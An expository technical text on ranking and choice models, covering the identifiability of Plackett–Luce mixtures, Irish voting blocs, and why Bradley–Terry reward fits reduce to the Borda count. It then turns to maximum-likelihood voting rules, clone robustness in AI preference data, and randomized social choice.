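Pairwise comparisons contain less information than rankings, especially when each comes from a different person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, settled a long-standing question by showing that two Bradley–Terry groups are generically identifiable if there are at least five options. Two groups are also generically identifiable from single choices from menus of three if there are at least four options.

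Counting again suggests why. Two groups with m options have 2m − 1 parameters. Four options give only six pairs for seven parameters, while five options give ten pairs for nine. Four options also form four menus of three, and each menu gives two independent frequencies, so together they give eight frequencies for the same seven parameters.

As with three options, there are exceptions. If the groups have weights of (8, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 9, 9, 9), a single Bradley–Terry model still fits the pairwise probabilities perfectly.

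*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example with four options. In one population, half the people rank A over B over C over D and half rank B over A over D over C. In another, half rank A over B over D over C and half rank B over A over C over D. If each person ranks only two or three of the options, the two populations give identical data. They differ in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which can only be seen when all four options are on the same ballot.

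Researchers studied rankings of language models' answers, for which annotators often compare only two at a time. In a test with artificial data, they trained a small language model to recover two to four groups from rankings of two to eight answers. With pairs, the model did no better than random guessing for three or four groups, but it recovered the groups once the rankings were long enough. To lengthen short rankings, the researchers generated extra answers with an untuned model and assumed that annotators would have ranked them last. On two datasets of such rankings, the whole method improved clustering by an average of 43.7% over simpler models. The same approach would not work for elections, because adding invented candidates to the bottom of every ballot provides no new information about the voters.

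Pairwise answers can also hide whether people have a preference at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that when people must choose one of two options and answer anonymously, no estimator can distinguish lasting disagreement from the forced answers of people who had no strict preference.

Real ballots are often incomplete rankings. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, work out what different kinds of partial ranking can reveal. If everybody lists their top l options and nothing more, k groups are not identifiable when l + 1 is at most 2k − 1. For two groups, they find that any of the following is enough:

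- everybody's top three options, in order;
- some people's top two, together with other people's answers to pairwise comparisons;
- rankings of sets of four options;
- single choices from menus of two, three and four.

An analyst can recover two groups from top-three ballots but not from top-two ballots alone, so asking each voter for a third choice may help more than surveying many more voters.

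A model can score each option with a weighted sum of features, such as a voter's age or a car's price, so that the number of parameters does not grow with the number of options. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, show that such a model also requires that differences in one feature not be predictable from differences in the others.

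In their example, two customers with incomes of 0.5 and 1 choose between two cars. The first car has a price of 0.6 and a fuel economy of 0.2, and the second has a price of 1 and a fuel economy of 0.5. The richer customer prefers the first car with probability 0.40, and the poorer customer prefers it with probability 0.45. Two explanations fit these data equally well because the more expensive car is also more economical. Higher income may make people like expensive cars, or it may make them dislike high prices but like good fuel economy even more strongly. These explanations imply opposite pricing decisions.

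If the condition holds and at least some voters submit full rankings, two groups with features are identifiable from four options, the same number as without features, so the theorem doesn't show that features allow fewer options. Features can still make the groups easier to interpret. The condition is usually easy to meet, and in the sushi data it holds for almost any sample of ten customers.

### Voting blocs in two Irish elections

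Irish voters can rank as many candidates as they like, which makes their elections unusually well suited to mixture models. *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate* (Gormley and Murphy, 2007) used EM to look for groups of voters in two of these elections.

The first was the 1997 presidential election, which had five candidates. The data came from seven opinion polls, most of them with about 1,100 respondents, and an exit poll of 2,498 voters. The first two polls, taken before the fifth candidate entered, showed a single bloc. Later polls showed two, then three, and the last three polls showed four. In some polls, one of the blocs was a "noise" group with equal weights for everybody, which absorbed voters who didn't fit elsewhere. These are the weights for the exit poll:

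| Share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 27% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 36% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 14% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Two blocs favour Mary McAleese, who won, and they differ mostly in their second preferences. Among voters in the 27% bloc who put McAleese first, the model gives about 65% of second preferences to Rosemary Scallon, the other conservative candidate, and only 6% to Mary Banotti, McAleese's main rival. In the 36% bloc, about 61% go to Banotti. These voters would look like a single group if only first preferences were counted.

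Zhao and colleagues single out this analysis as one to treat with caution. Four groups and five candidates are well inside the range where the groups are not identifiable in general, and the generic identifiability theorem needs at least six options. A second set of blocs with different sizes and preferences may fit exactly as well. Similar blocs appear in the last three polls, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one sample. This doesn't show that they are the only explanation, because every poll would have the same ambiguity.

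The second study used all 29,988 valid votes from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 general election, where nine candidates competed for three seats. The best model had 15 blocs, each with 2% to 10% of voters. Many follow party lines. The two candidates from Fianna Fáil, the largest party, dominate two blocs with 10% and 9% of the voters, and a bloc of 3% gives Sinn Féin's candidate a weight of 0.72. Others follow past or present coalitions, such as that of Fine Gael and Labour. One bloc supports a socialist and a Fianna Fáil candidate who had little in common except a high profile in the constituency, and Gormley and Murphy suspect that its voters lived in the same area.

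The two Fianna Fáil blocs have similar first and second preferences. They diverge only lower down the ballot, where one strongly favours the candidate of Fianna Fáil's coalition partner. The typical voter in this constituency ranked just three candidates, so much of the evidence for such differences comes from the minority who ranked more.

For this election, Gormley and Murphy replaced Plackett–Luce with William Benter's version of it, which raises the weights at each stage to a power between 0 and 1. This allows lower preferences to be more random than higher ones. When they fitted a single group, the powers for the sixth and seventh preferences were both 0.94, as if voters had chosen them almost as carefully as their first. With 15 blocs, the powers fell to 0.41 and 0.28. Ignoring the groups had therefore made these lower preferences look more carefully chosen than they were.

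It is less clear that there really were 15 blocs. Adding a group can't worsen the best possible fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop, and Gormley and Murphy used BIC. Under the usual form of BIC, a new bloc in Dublin West has to raise the total log-likelihood by about 46, or only 0.0015 per ballot. (Their manuscript prints a penalty twice as large.) In the exit poll, the same rule requires about 0.008 per voter. Smaller differences count as separate blocs in a larger sample, so the 15 blocs partly reflect the number of ballots.

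They also tried choosing the number of groups by predicting held-out ballots. This always favoured the largest number they had fitted, which they attributed to overfitting. But held-out ballots are normally used to detect overfitting. It seems more likely that the electorate doesn't consist of a few Plackett–Luce groups, and that each extra group improves the approximation a little. If so, the blocs are still a useful summary of the votes, but their number is somewhat arbitrary.

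### Priors and partial rankings

In *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, Mollica and Tardella (2015) put a prior distribution on the weights and shares. They treat a voter's unranked options as lower than the ranked ones, in no particular order, so the likelihood includes only the choices the voter made.

Their prior has the same effect as adding a few imaginary ballots. In the EM algorithm, it adds a constant to the number of times a group picks each option, which keeps the weights from growing without limit, as it does for a single model. With a flat prior, the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood.

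To measure uncertainty, Mollica and Tardella extend the sampler that uses exponential waiting times, so that each round also draws a group for each ballot and a share for each group. The sampler may swap the groups' labels partway through a run. Averaging the draws as they are would then make the groups look more alike than they are, so Mollica and Tardella relabel the draws first.

They also recommend checking the fit separately for voters who ranked different numbers of options. People who list one candidate may have different tastes from people who list six, and a model that assumes otherwise can produce spurious groups to account for the difference.

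A prior doesn't make the groups identifiable. In the three-option example, more ballots would not narrow the range of 33% to 66% for A's supporters, and the prior alone would determine which values in that range looked most plausible. Sampling can reveal such a range, whereas EM reports only a single point within it.

### More flexible models and their price

If the analyst can observe a relevant difference between voters, such as the region they live in, fitting each type separately is much easier because each fit is an ordinary concave problem. However, the model then cannot represent hidden disagreement within a type.

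Mixed logit goes further than a handful of groups and lets the scores vary continuously from person to person. The chance of choosing option i from a menu is the average of Luce's formula over the population:

P(i, S) = ∫ [e<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup> / (sum of e<sup>θ<sub>j</sub></sup> over S)] f(θ) dθ,

where f is the distribution of scores. The integral usually has no simple formula, so software draws many sets of scores at random and averages the results. If the scores for ten options follow a joint normal distribution, there are 9 average differences between scores and 45 variances and covariances to estimate.

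Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. For rankings, this can be done by creating one group for each possible ranking, with extremely unequal weights as in the 55–45 example and a share equal to the probability of that ranking. But ten options could require millions of groups, so the theorem guarantees little in practice. The theorem allows the distribution of scores to take any form, while an analyst has to pick one that the data can support. A poor fit therefore can refute only the distribution the analyst chose, not mixed logit in general.

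Nonparametric models avoid some of these choices. Mollica and Tardella compare their model with one by François Caron and others that has no fixed limit on the number of groups. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, use one set of scores for everybody but don't assume a particular noise distribution. Their algorithms need only an upper limit on the noise's variance and the assumption that the noise is log-concave. They recover the order of the scores, except between options whose scores are nearly equal, with close to the smallest possible number of observations. The task is harder if people report only their first choice, because the data then contain little information about options that rarely win. Their approach protects against errors from assuming the wrong noise distribution, but it doesn't account for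 a population with several sets of scores.

The most flexible approach estimates each ranking's probability by its observed frequency. With 5,000 ballots and ten options, at least 99.8% of the possible rankings will never appear, so this approach provides almost no information about rare rankings. The same ballots can still estimate simple summaries without any model. For example, they give the share of voters who prefer one option to another with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points.

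| Model | Disagreement it can express | Data needed | Guarantee of estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Plackett–Luce model | Random variation around one set of scores | Rankings or pairs that satisfy Ford's condition | One maximum, which fast algorithms find |
| One set of scores with unknown noise | The same, with any log-concave noise | Full rankings or first choices | Correct order except for near-ties |
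| Normal noise with a spread for each option | Some options divide people more than others | Full rankings | None once the spreads are estimated; there may be no maximum |
| Plackett–Luce for each observed type | Differences between known types | Each voter's type, and enough ballots from each | As for one Plackett–Luce model |
| k Plackett–Luce groups | Differences between hidden groups | Rankings of at least four options for two groups, and more for more groups | Identifiable for two groups and generically for more; EM may stop at a local peak |
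| Mixed logit | Continuous variation; in the limit, any random utility model | Informative features or several choices per person | Can approximate anything, but may have several peaks |
| Any distribution over rankings | Everything | Many ballots for each possible ranking | Frequencies approach the true probabilities |

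## From fitted scores to a collective ranking: which voting rule results

Sorting options by their fitted scores turns a profile into a ranking, so it is a voting rule, even if the analyst thinks of it as statistics. One very common method is to fit a Bradley–Terry model, with a separate score for each option, to everybody's pairwise preferences. This ranks the options by Borda score, a rule more than two centuries old.

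### Condorcet's model and Kemeny's rule

Condorcet's model of voters' errors has one parameter, the probability p of getting a pairwise comparison right, which is above 1/2. If a possible true ranking agrees with K of the N pairwise preferences in a profile, it gives the ballots a probability proportional to

p<sup>K</sup>(1 − p)<sup>N−K</sup>.

For any p above 1/2, the likelihood grows with K, so the maximum-likelihood ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise preferences. This is Kemeny's ranking, and the analyst can find it without knowing p. In the 55–45 profile, A over B over C agrees with ten more preferences than B over A over C does. If p is 0.7, the ballots are about 4,800 times as probable under the first ranking as under the second.

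Condorcet solved the problem only for two and three options. In *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia credit Peyton Young with solving the general case two centuries later, and note that people have often used his solution to argue for Kemeny's rule.

The argument depends on whether the group wants the most likely ranking or the option most likely to be the best, because the most likely ranking need not start with that option. To find the option, we can assume all rankings are equally likely beforehand and, for each option, add up the probabilities of the ballots under every ranking that puts it first. In the 55–45 profile, A comes out ahead if p is above about 0.512, and B if p is lower. When voters are barely better than a coin toss, the probability of the ballots rises almost linearly with K, the number of preferences a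 ranking agrees with, so the option whose rankings have the highest total K comes out ahead. The two rankings with A on top agree with 210 and 110 preferences, for a total of 320, and the two with B on top agree with 200 and 190, for a total of 390.

One can also model only which option is best, without ranking the others. Suppose B is the best, and a voter prefers it to each other option with probability p. If the model treats the remaining options alike, each must win a comparison with another with probability 1/2. The likelihood then depends only on how many comparisons B wins, so the estimate is the Borda winner. Xia and Conitzer show in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders* that when the aim is to find a single winner, Borda is the only rule treating all options alike that results from a model with independent comparisons.

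### Which rules can be estimates

In 2005, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm started from well-known voting rules instead and asked whether any noise model would make each one a maximum-likelihood estimate, provided that voters make their errors independently and with the same probabilities. Conitzer and Xia, with Matthew Rognlie, later showed that a rule that treats all options alike has such a model exactly when each ballot awards points to every possible collective ranking and the ranking with the most points wins.

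To prove the first direction, we take logarithms. A rule that maximises a product of probabilities also maximises the sum of their logarithms, and those logarithms are the points. For the other direction, we give each ballot a probability proportional to 2 raised to its points. These probabilities must add up to 1 for each true ranking. Because the rule treats all options alike, the divisor that ensures this is the same for every true ranking, so it doesn't affect which one wins.

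Here are the resulting models for Kemeny and Borda when the true ranking is A over B over C:

| Ballot | Kemeny: points | Kemeny: probability | Borda: points | Borda: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 3 | 38% | 5 | 43% |
| A over C over B | 2 | 19% | 4 | 22% |
| B over A over C | 2 | 19% | 4 | 22% |
| B over C over A | 1 | 10% | 2 | 5% |
| C over A over B | 1 | 10% | 2 | 5% |
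| C over B over A | 0 | 5% | 1 | 3% |

Apart from a constant, the points differ only in how many a ballot loses when it goes from one wrong pair to two, which is one under Kemeny and two under Borda. This changes the winner of the 55–45 profile, because under Borda's model A over B over C gets 365 points and B over A over C gets 400. Probably no group knows its members' errors well enough to choose between these models, so the statistical argument alone isn't enough to choose a rule.

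Requiring a voting rule to be a maximum-likelihood estimator excludes some rules. If two groups of voters produce the same maximum-likelihood ranking, the two groups together must produce it as well, because their likelihoods multiply. Copeland's rule, Bucklin, maximin and ranked pairs all fail this test, so no model with independent, identically distributed errors makes any of them a maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking.

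Conitzer and Sandholm found a noise model for single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, but the model needs some errors to be infinitely less likely than others. Conitzer and colleagues prove that no noise model with ordinary probabilities works for this rule unless the number of voters is limited.

### Why a Bradley–Terry fit gives the Borda order

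Suppose the data contain equally many comparisons of every pair, and let p<sub>ij</sub> be the share in which people prefer option i to option j. Each option has its own score θ<sub>i</sub>, which the analyst may set freely. Writing σ(t) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), the log-likelihood is proportional to

ℓ(θ) = sum over all pairs of [p<sub>ij</sub> log σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>) + p<sub>ji</sub> log σ(θ<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)].

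The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so most terms cancel when we differentiate with respect to θ<sub>i</sub>. What remains is the sum of p<sub>ij</sub> − σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>) over the other options. At the maximum this is zero for every i:

sum over j of p<sub>ij</sub> = sum over j of σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>).

The left-hand side is the option's Borda score times the number of opponents. The right-hand side is the model's value for the same quantity. The best fit therefore reproduces every Borda score exactly, even if it fits the individual pairs badly.

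It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher θ. The two sums for option i leave out i itself, so different options have different lists of opponents. To fix this, add 1/2 to both sides, as if each option also tied with itself. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the right-hand side becomes f(θ<sub>i</sub>), where

f(t) = sum over all options k of σ(t − θ<sub>k</sub>).

This function is strictly increasing and the same for every option, so the option with the larger left-hand side must have the larger score. Sorting by θ and sorting by Borda score therefore give the same ranking.

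Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a similar proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its history. Ernst Zermelo published the matching condition in a 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model, which makes the result unsurprising, since a better player should win more games. Lowell Anderson and three co-authors stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009. The proof above makes no assumption about where the comparisons come from, so it also covers voters who want different things.

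In 2024, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the result for AI reward models, the scoring functions that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to train a language model. Kim, Zhang and colleagues also prove the equivalence in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) and credit it to Siththaranjan et al. Developers who fit one free score per answer to the choices of people who disagree are therefore implicitly ranking the answers by Borda count.

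### The fit of the 55–45 profile to pairs

The 100 ballots in the 55–45 profile contain 100 comparisons of each pair, so the theorem applies. The best-fitting weights are 0.326 for A, 0.553 for B and 0.121 for C, which puts B first.

| Preference | Voters | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit gives A a 37% chance of beating B, although 55% of voters prefer A. It also gives A a 73% chance of beating C, although only 55% of voters prefer A to C. The two errors cancel in A's total, since 37 + 73 = 55 + 55, and B's fitted total of 63 + 82 also matches its actual total of 45 + 100. B's unanimous win over C requires a large gap between their scores, while A's narrow win over C requires a small one, so A can't score above B and also be only slightly above C.

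More ballots in the same proportions would not change these numbers, but the standard errors would shrink, and the analyst would become more confident that most people prefer B to A.

### When the equivalence holds

This result depends on comparing every pair equally often. More generally, if an experimenter draws both options in each comparison independently from one distribution, the theorem holds for a weighted Borda score, which is an option's chance of beating an opponent drawn from that distribution. This score depends on how often the experimenter asks about each pair. In the 55–45 profile, A comes first if the experimenter asks about A and B more than 4.5 times as often as about each of the other pairs.

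If the pairs don't come from one distribution in this way, an option's fitted rank need not match its rank by share of wins. Suppose X beats Z by 6 to 4, Z beats Y by 100 to 1, and nobody compares X with Y. Z has won 94% of its comparisons and X only 60%, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts X above Z because it accounts for the strength of opponents, which is usually what people want from a tournament ranking.

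The proof also requires a finite solution, which exists only if the data satisfy Ford's condition. A ridge penalty guarantees a finite solution even when they don't. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that subtracting (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood adds a term in λθ<sub>i</sub> to the model's side of the matching condition. That side still increases with the score, so the order is still Borda's.

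The derivation also depends on the logistic function. With normal noise, the condition at the maximum gives more weight to errors in lopsided pairs, so the order can differ from Borda's.

The proof also doesn't cover a Plackett–Luce model fitted to whole rankings. That fit matches the number of times voters pick each option across all stages of the ballot, not its number of pairwise wins. If 51 voters rank A over B over C and 49 rank C over B over A, the Borda points are 102 for A, 100 for B and 98 for C, but the Plackett–Luce fit puts B first by a wide margin. To get the Borda order from rankings, the analyst has to break each ballot into all its pairs before fitting.

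### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Before fitting a model, some analysts take every pair of options that several people have compared, keep only the majority's answer, and treat the minority's answers as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI developers do this with their annotators' judgements.

When the model is fitted to majority labels, every p<sub>ij</sub> is 0 or 1, and the sum of an option's shares is the number of pairwise majority votes it wins. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks options by that number, which is Copeland's rule. In the 55–45 profile, with the same voters, B wins if the model is fitted to the raw answers, but A wins if it is fitted to the majority labels.

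Fitting scores to majority labels nearly always requires a penalty, because a Condorcet winner never loses a labelled comparison, which violates Ford's condition. With λ = 0.1, the scores for the 55–45 profile are 1.76, 0 and −1.76. Although the vote between A and B was 55 to 45, the fitted chance that A beats B is 85%, and it approaches 100% as the penalty shrinks.

Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority, which makes its result more sensitive to small changes than Borda's. B would become the Copeland winner if six of A's supporters switched to B, but 12 of B's supporters would have to switch to A to make A the Borda winner.

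### Conditions the fitted ranking meets and fails

Models fitted this way have been used in real or planned decisions. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney, fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers, and used the result to help a kidney exchange algorithm set priorities. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a food rescue charity, fitting a separate Thurstone model to each stakeholder's answers and combining the predictions with the Borda rule. Freedman and colleagues did not choose a voting rule, but to the extent that their pairs were evenly sampled, they were in effect using the Borda rule too.

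In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia describe both projects and examine whether such fits satisfy the usual conditions on voting rules. Their results cover Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model with equal spreads, and many other models in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference in scores.

*Pareto efficiency* requires the collective ranking to respect a clear overall advantage. Suppose option i wins most of its comparisons with j and, against every third option, has more wins and fewer losses than j. The fit then never puts i below j. If it did, swapping their scores would raise the likelihood, which the fit already maximizes. This guarantee requires that each option's score be fitted freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that when scores are tied to shared features, the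 fitted ranking can reverse even a unanimous preference.

*Monotonicity* requires that an extra win for i over j never lower i's score relative to any other option's, and never raise j's. This is difficult to prove because one new comparison shifts all the scores at once. Monotonicity holds as long as the function that turns score differences into probabilities is smooth, strictly increasing and log-concave. Someone who chooses A over B can therefore be sure that the answer won't hurt A. The answer can still change the order of other options. In one of the simulated data sets, extra wins for the second option over the third made the first and fourth options trade places.

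The fits fail *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the collective ranking to follow the majority votes whenever these form a ranking without cycles. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example much like the 55–45 profile, in which A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.316 for B and −1.256 for C, so B again ranks above A even though the majority prefers A to B.

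They also estimated how often this happens with three options. When they drew each majority's share uniformly between 50% and 100%, the Bradley–Terry fit broke the majority order in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone's model in 17.8%. The Borda equivalence explains the Bradley–Terry figure. If every pair has equally many comparisons, B overtakes A when B's share against C exceeds A's share against C by more than twice A's lead over an even split with B. In the 55–45 profile, the difference is 45 points and the threshold is 10. With uniform shares, B overtakes A with probability 1/12 and C overtakes B with the same probability, for a total of 1/6. The wrong option comes first in only half of these cases. Real majorities are not uniformly distributed, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

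The last condition, *separability*, requires that if the fits to two data sets both put i above j, the fit to the combined data does too. In the first data set, X beats Z by 6 to 4 and Z beats Y by 100 to 1. In the second, X again beats Z by 6 to 4, and Y beats X by 100 to 1. Both fits put X above Z. But the pooled data overwhelmingly favor Z over Y and Y over X, so the combined fit puts Z first and X last, which violates separability. Noothigattu and colleagues find this perfectly sensible, and that seems right, because the twenty comparisons between X and Z, which X won by only 12 to 8, shouldn't outweigh about two hundred nearly unanimous ones.

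The Bradley–Terry failure comes entirely from the uneven comparisons. When each data set compares every pair equally often, the fit gives the Borda order, and adding two sets of Borda scores can't reverse an order they agree on. With three options, Thurstone's model still fails in about 1.5% of cases when every pair is compared equally often.

### Near-duplicate options

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding a copy of a candidate, called a clone, should not change who wins an election. Two options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. B and C are clones in the 55–45 profile because 55 voters rank them second and third and the other 45 rank them first and second.

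B is the Borda winner only because C is in the contest. Against B alone, A wins by 55 to 45. C is effectively a version of B that everybody likes a little less. A's supporters could reverse the Borda result by entering a slightly worse version of A. If every voter ranked it just below A, A would have 210 points and B 190.

Adding a clone can also change which option comes first when nobody prefers the clone to the original or the original to the clone. Suppose that 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to D, and 68% prefer B to D. A's shares add up to 1.15 and B's to 1.13, so A comes first. Now add a copy of D that does as well as D against A and B. A's total rises to 1.75 and B's to 1.81, so B comes first, even though the preferences among A, B and D haven't changed.

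This is a practical problem for comparisons of AI-written text, because a language model may produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit with a ridge penalty is not robust to such near-copies. They represent each option as a point in a space where similar options lie close together, and propose giving less weight to options in crowded areas. An option's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other option in the data, and a comparison between two options counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

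In their illustration, the space is a unit square with options at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the option at (1, 1) is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The pair's combined weight is 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone.

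The weighted fit ranks options by a weighted average of their win shares. In the example with D, giving D and its copy each half the usual weight restores the original totals and puts A back in first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies can change the weighted scores only slightly if every person values similar options similarly.

The 55–45 profile does not meet that condition. B and C are clones in Tideman's sense, but all 100 voters prefer B to C, whereas the theorem's near-copies would almost tie. Even if B and C shared the weight of a single option, B would still beat A, with a weighted score of 0.6 to A's 0.525. The remedy therefore works against paraphrases but not against an opponent who deliberately enters an inferior version of an option.

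The researchers also tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of answers changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely moved the averages under the weighted fit. This shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers caution that it doesn't show how often. They built the data to contain distinct categories, and no human judged the answers. The weights also depend on the similarity measure, so someone still has to decide when two answers count as nearly the same.

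Competitors may create near-copies on purpose. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* shows that, on leaderboards that rank AI models from users' pairwise votes, a company can under some conditions improve the rank of its best model by submitting several variants of it. Luck alone can help, because if five equally good variants have independent estimation errors, the highest score among them will be 1.16 standard errors too high on average. The paper proposes having each company rank its own models and using those rankings to correct the estimates, which limits what a company can gain from clones. Maximal lotteries, a rule that may choose at random, are unaffected by exact copies but can still change when near-copies are added.

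### Compromise or majority

Defenders of Borda say it finds a compromise. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the rule rewards breadth of acceptability more than depth of support. In the 55–45 profile, B is first or second on every ballot, while A is last on 45 of them. A committee that has to work together afterwards might well prefer B, and on this view A's low fitted score is appropriate because A divides the group. Critics usually object that the same tendency favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

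The majoritarian objection is that 55 of 100 people want A more than anything else and don't get it. They could also have made A win by misreporting their preferences. If 36 of them had ranked C above B, A would have had 110 points and B 109. Under pairwise majority voting, they would have no reason to misreport, since A already beats both B and C.

For this profile, the majoritarian case seems stronger. B looks like a compromise because it beats C, a clone of B that nobody would choose. If C were a serious alternative with supporters of its own, a wide win over it would be better evidence of how acceptable B is.

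Unlike an openly chosen Borda count, a fitted model can misstate what the majority prefers. *A general concept of majority rule* (Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman, 2002) defines majority preference for any random utility model. A majority prefers i to j if i is more likely than j to have the higher value. By this definition, the Bradley–Terry fit of the 55–45 profile describes a population in which 63% prefer B to A, although the majority in the profile prefers A. A group may still elect B as a compromise, but an analyst would be wrong to report that most people prefer B.

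If the Plackett–Luce model is true, plurality, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all rank the options by weight, given enough ballots. This is because, of any two options, the one with the larger weight gets more first places, wins the majority vote between them, and does better against every third option. Comparing the rules' results is therefore a quick check on the model, since a clear disagreement in a large sample means that the model doesn't fit.

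In practice the rules may agree fairly often. In 2007, Michael Regenwetter and three co-authors analysed ballots from four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates. They found strong statistical support for close agreement among the Condorcet, Borda and plurality results. Members could leave candidates unranked, so the researchers had to infer some preferences, and they used several models to check whether their conclusions depended on the choice of model. Regenwetter and colleagues had warned in 2002 that inferred majorities can depend critically on that choice.

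Four elections in one professional association are a small sample, and its members may be less divided than a national electorate. Agreement between the rules doesn't show that the voters obey Luce's axiom. A wins under all three rules in the population with weights of (8, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 9), even though the axiom fails there.

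## Choosing by lottery: what the axioms permit a group to do

In the 55–45 profile, electing A leaves 45 voters with their last choice, and electing B overrides a majority. The group could instead hold a lottery with chances that depend on the ballots. It would then choose each option on each menu with some probability, as in a random utility model, so regularity and Luce's axiom can be applied to the group itself.

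### Random dictatorship

The simplest lottery, called random dictatorship, draws one voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite among the available options. Despite its name, it gives every voter the same influence. In the 55–45 profile, it chooses A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, and it never chooses C.

Random dictatorship is a general random utility model with the profile as its distribution over rankings. It therefore satisfies regularity: adding options never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there, because a voter who picks A from a long menu would also pick A from any shorter menu that includes it. Random dictatorship can violate Luce's axiom, however, as it does with the 55–45 profile.

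Voters have no reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if the lottery draws it, and then the option ranked first on it wins. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that a 1977 theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that only random dictatorships both give voters no reason to lie and never choose an option that everybody ranks below the same alternative.

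The obvious weakness is that only first choices count. If every member of a committee has a different favourite but all rank the same candidate second, that candidate has no chance of being chosen.

### From independence to fixed voting weights

Perhaps some other lottery could reward such compromises and still behave consistently. The first important result on this came from Barberá and Sonnenschein (1978), in *Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings*. They considered a group that draws a whole collective ranking at random, under two conditions:

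- if every voter prefers x to y, the drawn ranking puts x above y;
- the chance that it puts x above y depends only on which voters prefer x to y.

Every set of voters then has a fixed power, which is the chance that the group ranks x above y when exactly those voters do. This power is the same for every pair of options.

Power is also subadditive, meaning that two disjoint sets of voters, K and L, have at most as much power together as the sum of their individual powers. Suppose K ranks x over z over y, L ranks y over x over z, and everyone else ranks z over y over x. Both K and L prefer x to z, but only K prefers x to y and only L prefers y to z. Any ranking that puts x above z must also put x above y or y above z, so the chance that x is above z is at most the chance that x is above y plus the chance that y is above z.

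Random dictatorship satisfies these conditions, but so do other lotteries when there are few options. With up to five options, there are always two rankings that agree on exactly the pairs on which all the voters agree, and the group can choose between them by tossing a fair coin. With three voters, each voter alone then has a power of 1/2, because when one voter disagrees with the other two about a pair, the group's ranking follows that voter with probability 1/2.

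McLennan (1980), in *Randomized preference aggregation*, proved that this freedom disappears once there are at least six options. Power is then additive, so every voter has a fixed weight and the chance of ranking x above y is the total weight of the voters who do. A short argument shows why six options are enough. Divide the voters into three sets, and let them rank six options as follows:

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
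|---|---|
| K | X2, X3, Y1, X1, Y2, Y3 |
| L | X1, X3, Y2, X2, Y1, Y3 |
| M | X1, X2, Y3, X3, Y1, Y2 |

Only K ranks Y1 above X1, only L ranks Y2 above X2, and only M ranks Y3 above X3. A collective ranking can include at most one of these three preferences. If it put Y1 above X1 and Y2 above X2, it would also have to put X1 above Y2 and X2 above Y1, because all the voters do. Y1 would then be above X1, X1 above Y2, Y2 above X2, and X2 above Y1, which is a cycle. The powers of K, L and M therefore add up to at most 1. By subadditivity they add up to at least 1, since the three sets together include everybody, so they add up to exactly 1. The power of K and L together is 1 minus the power of M, so it equals the sum of their separate powers.

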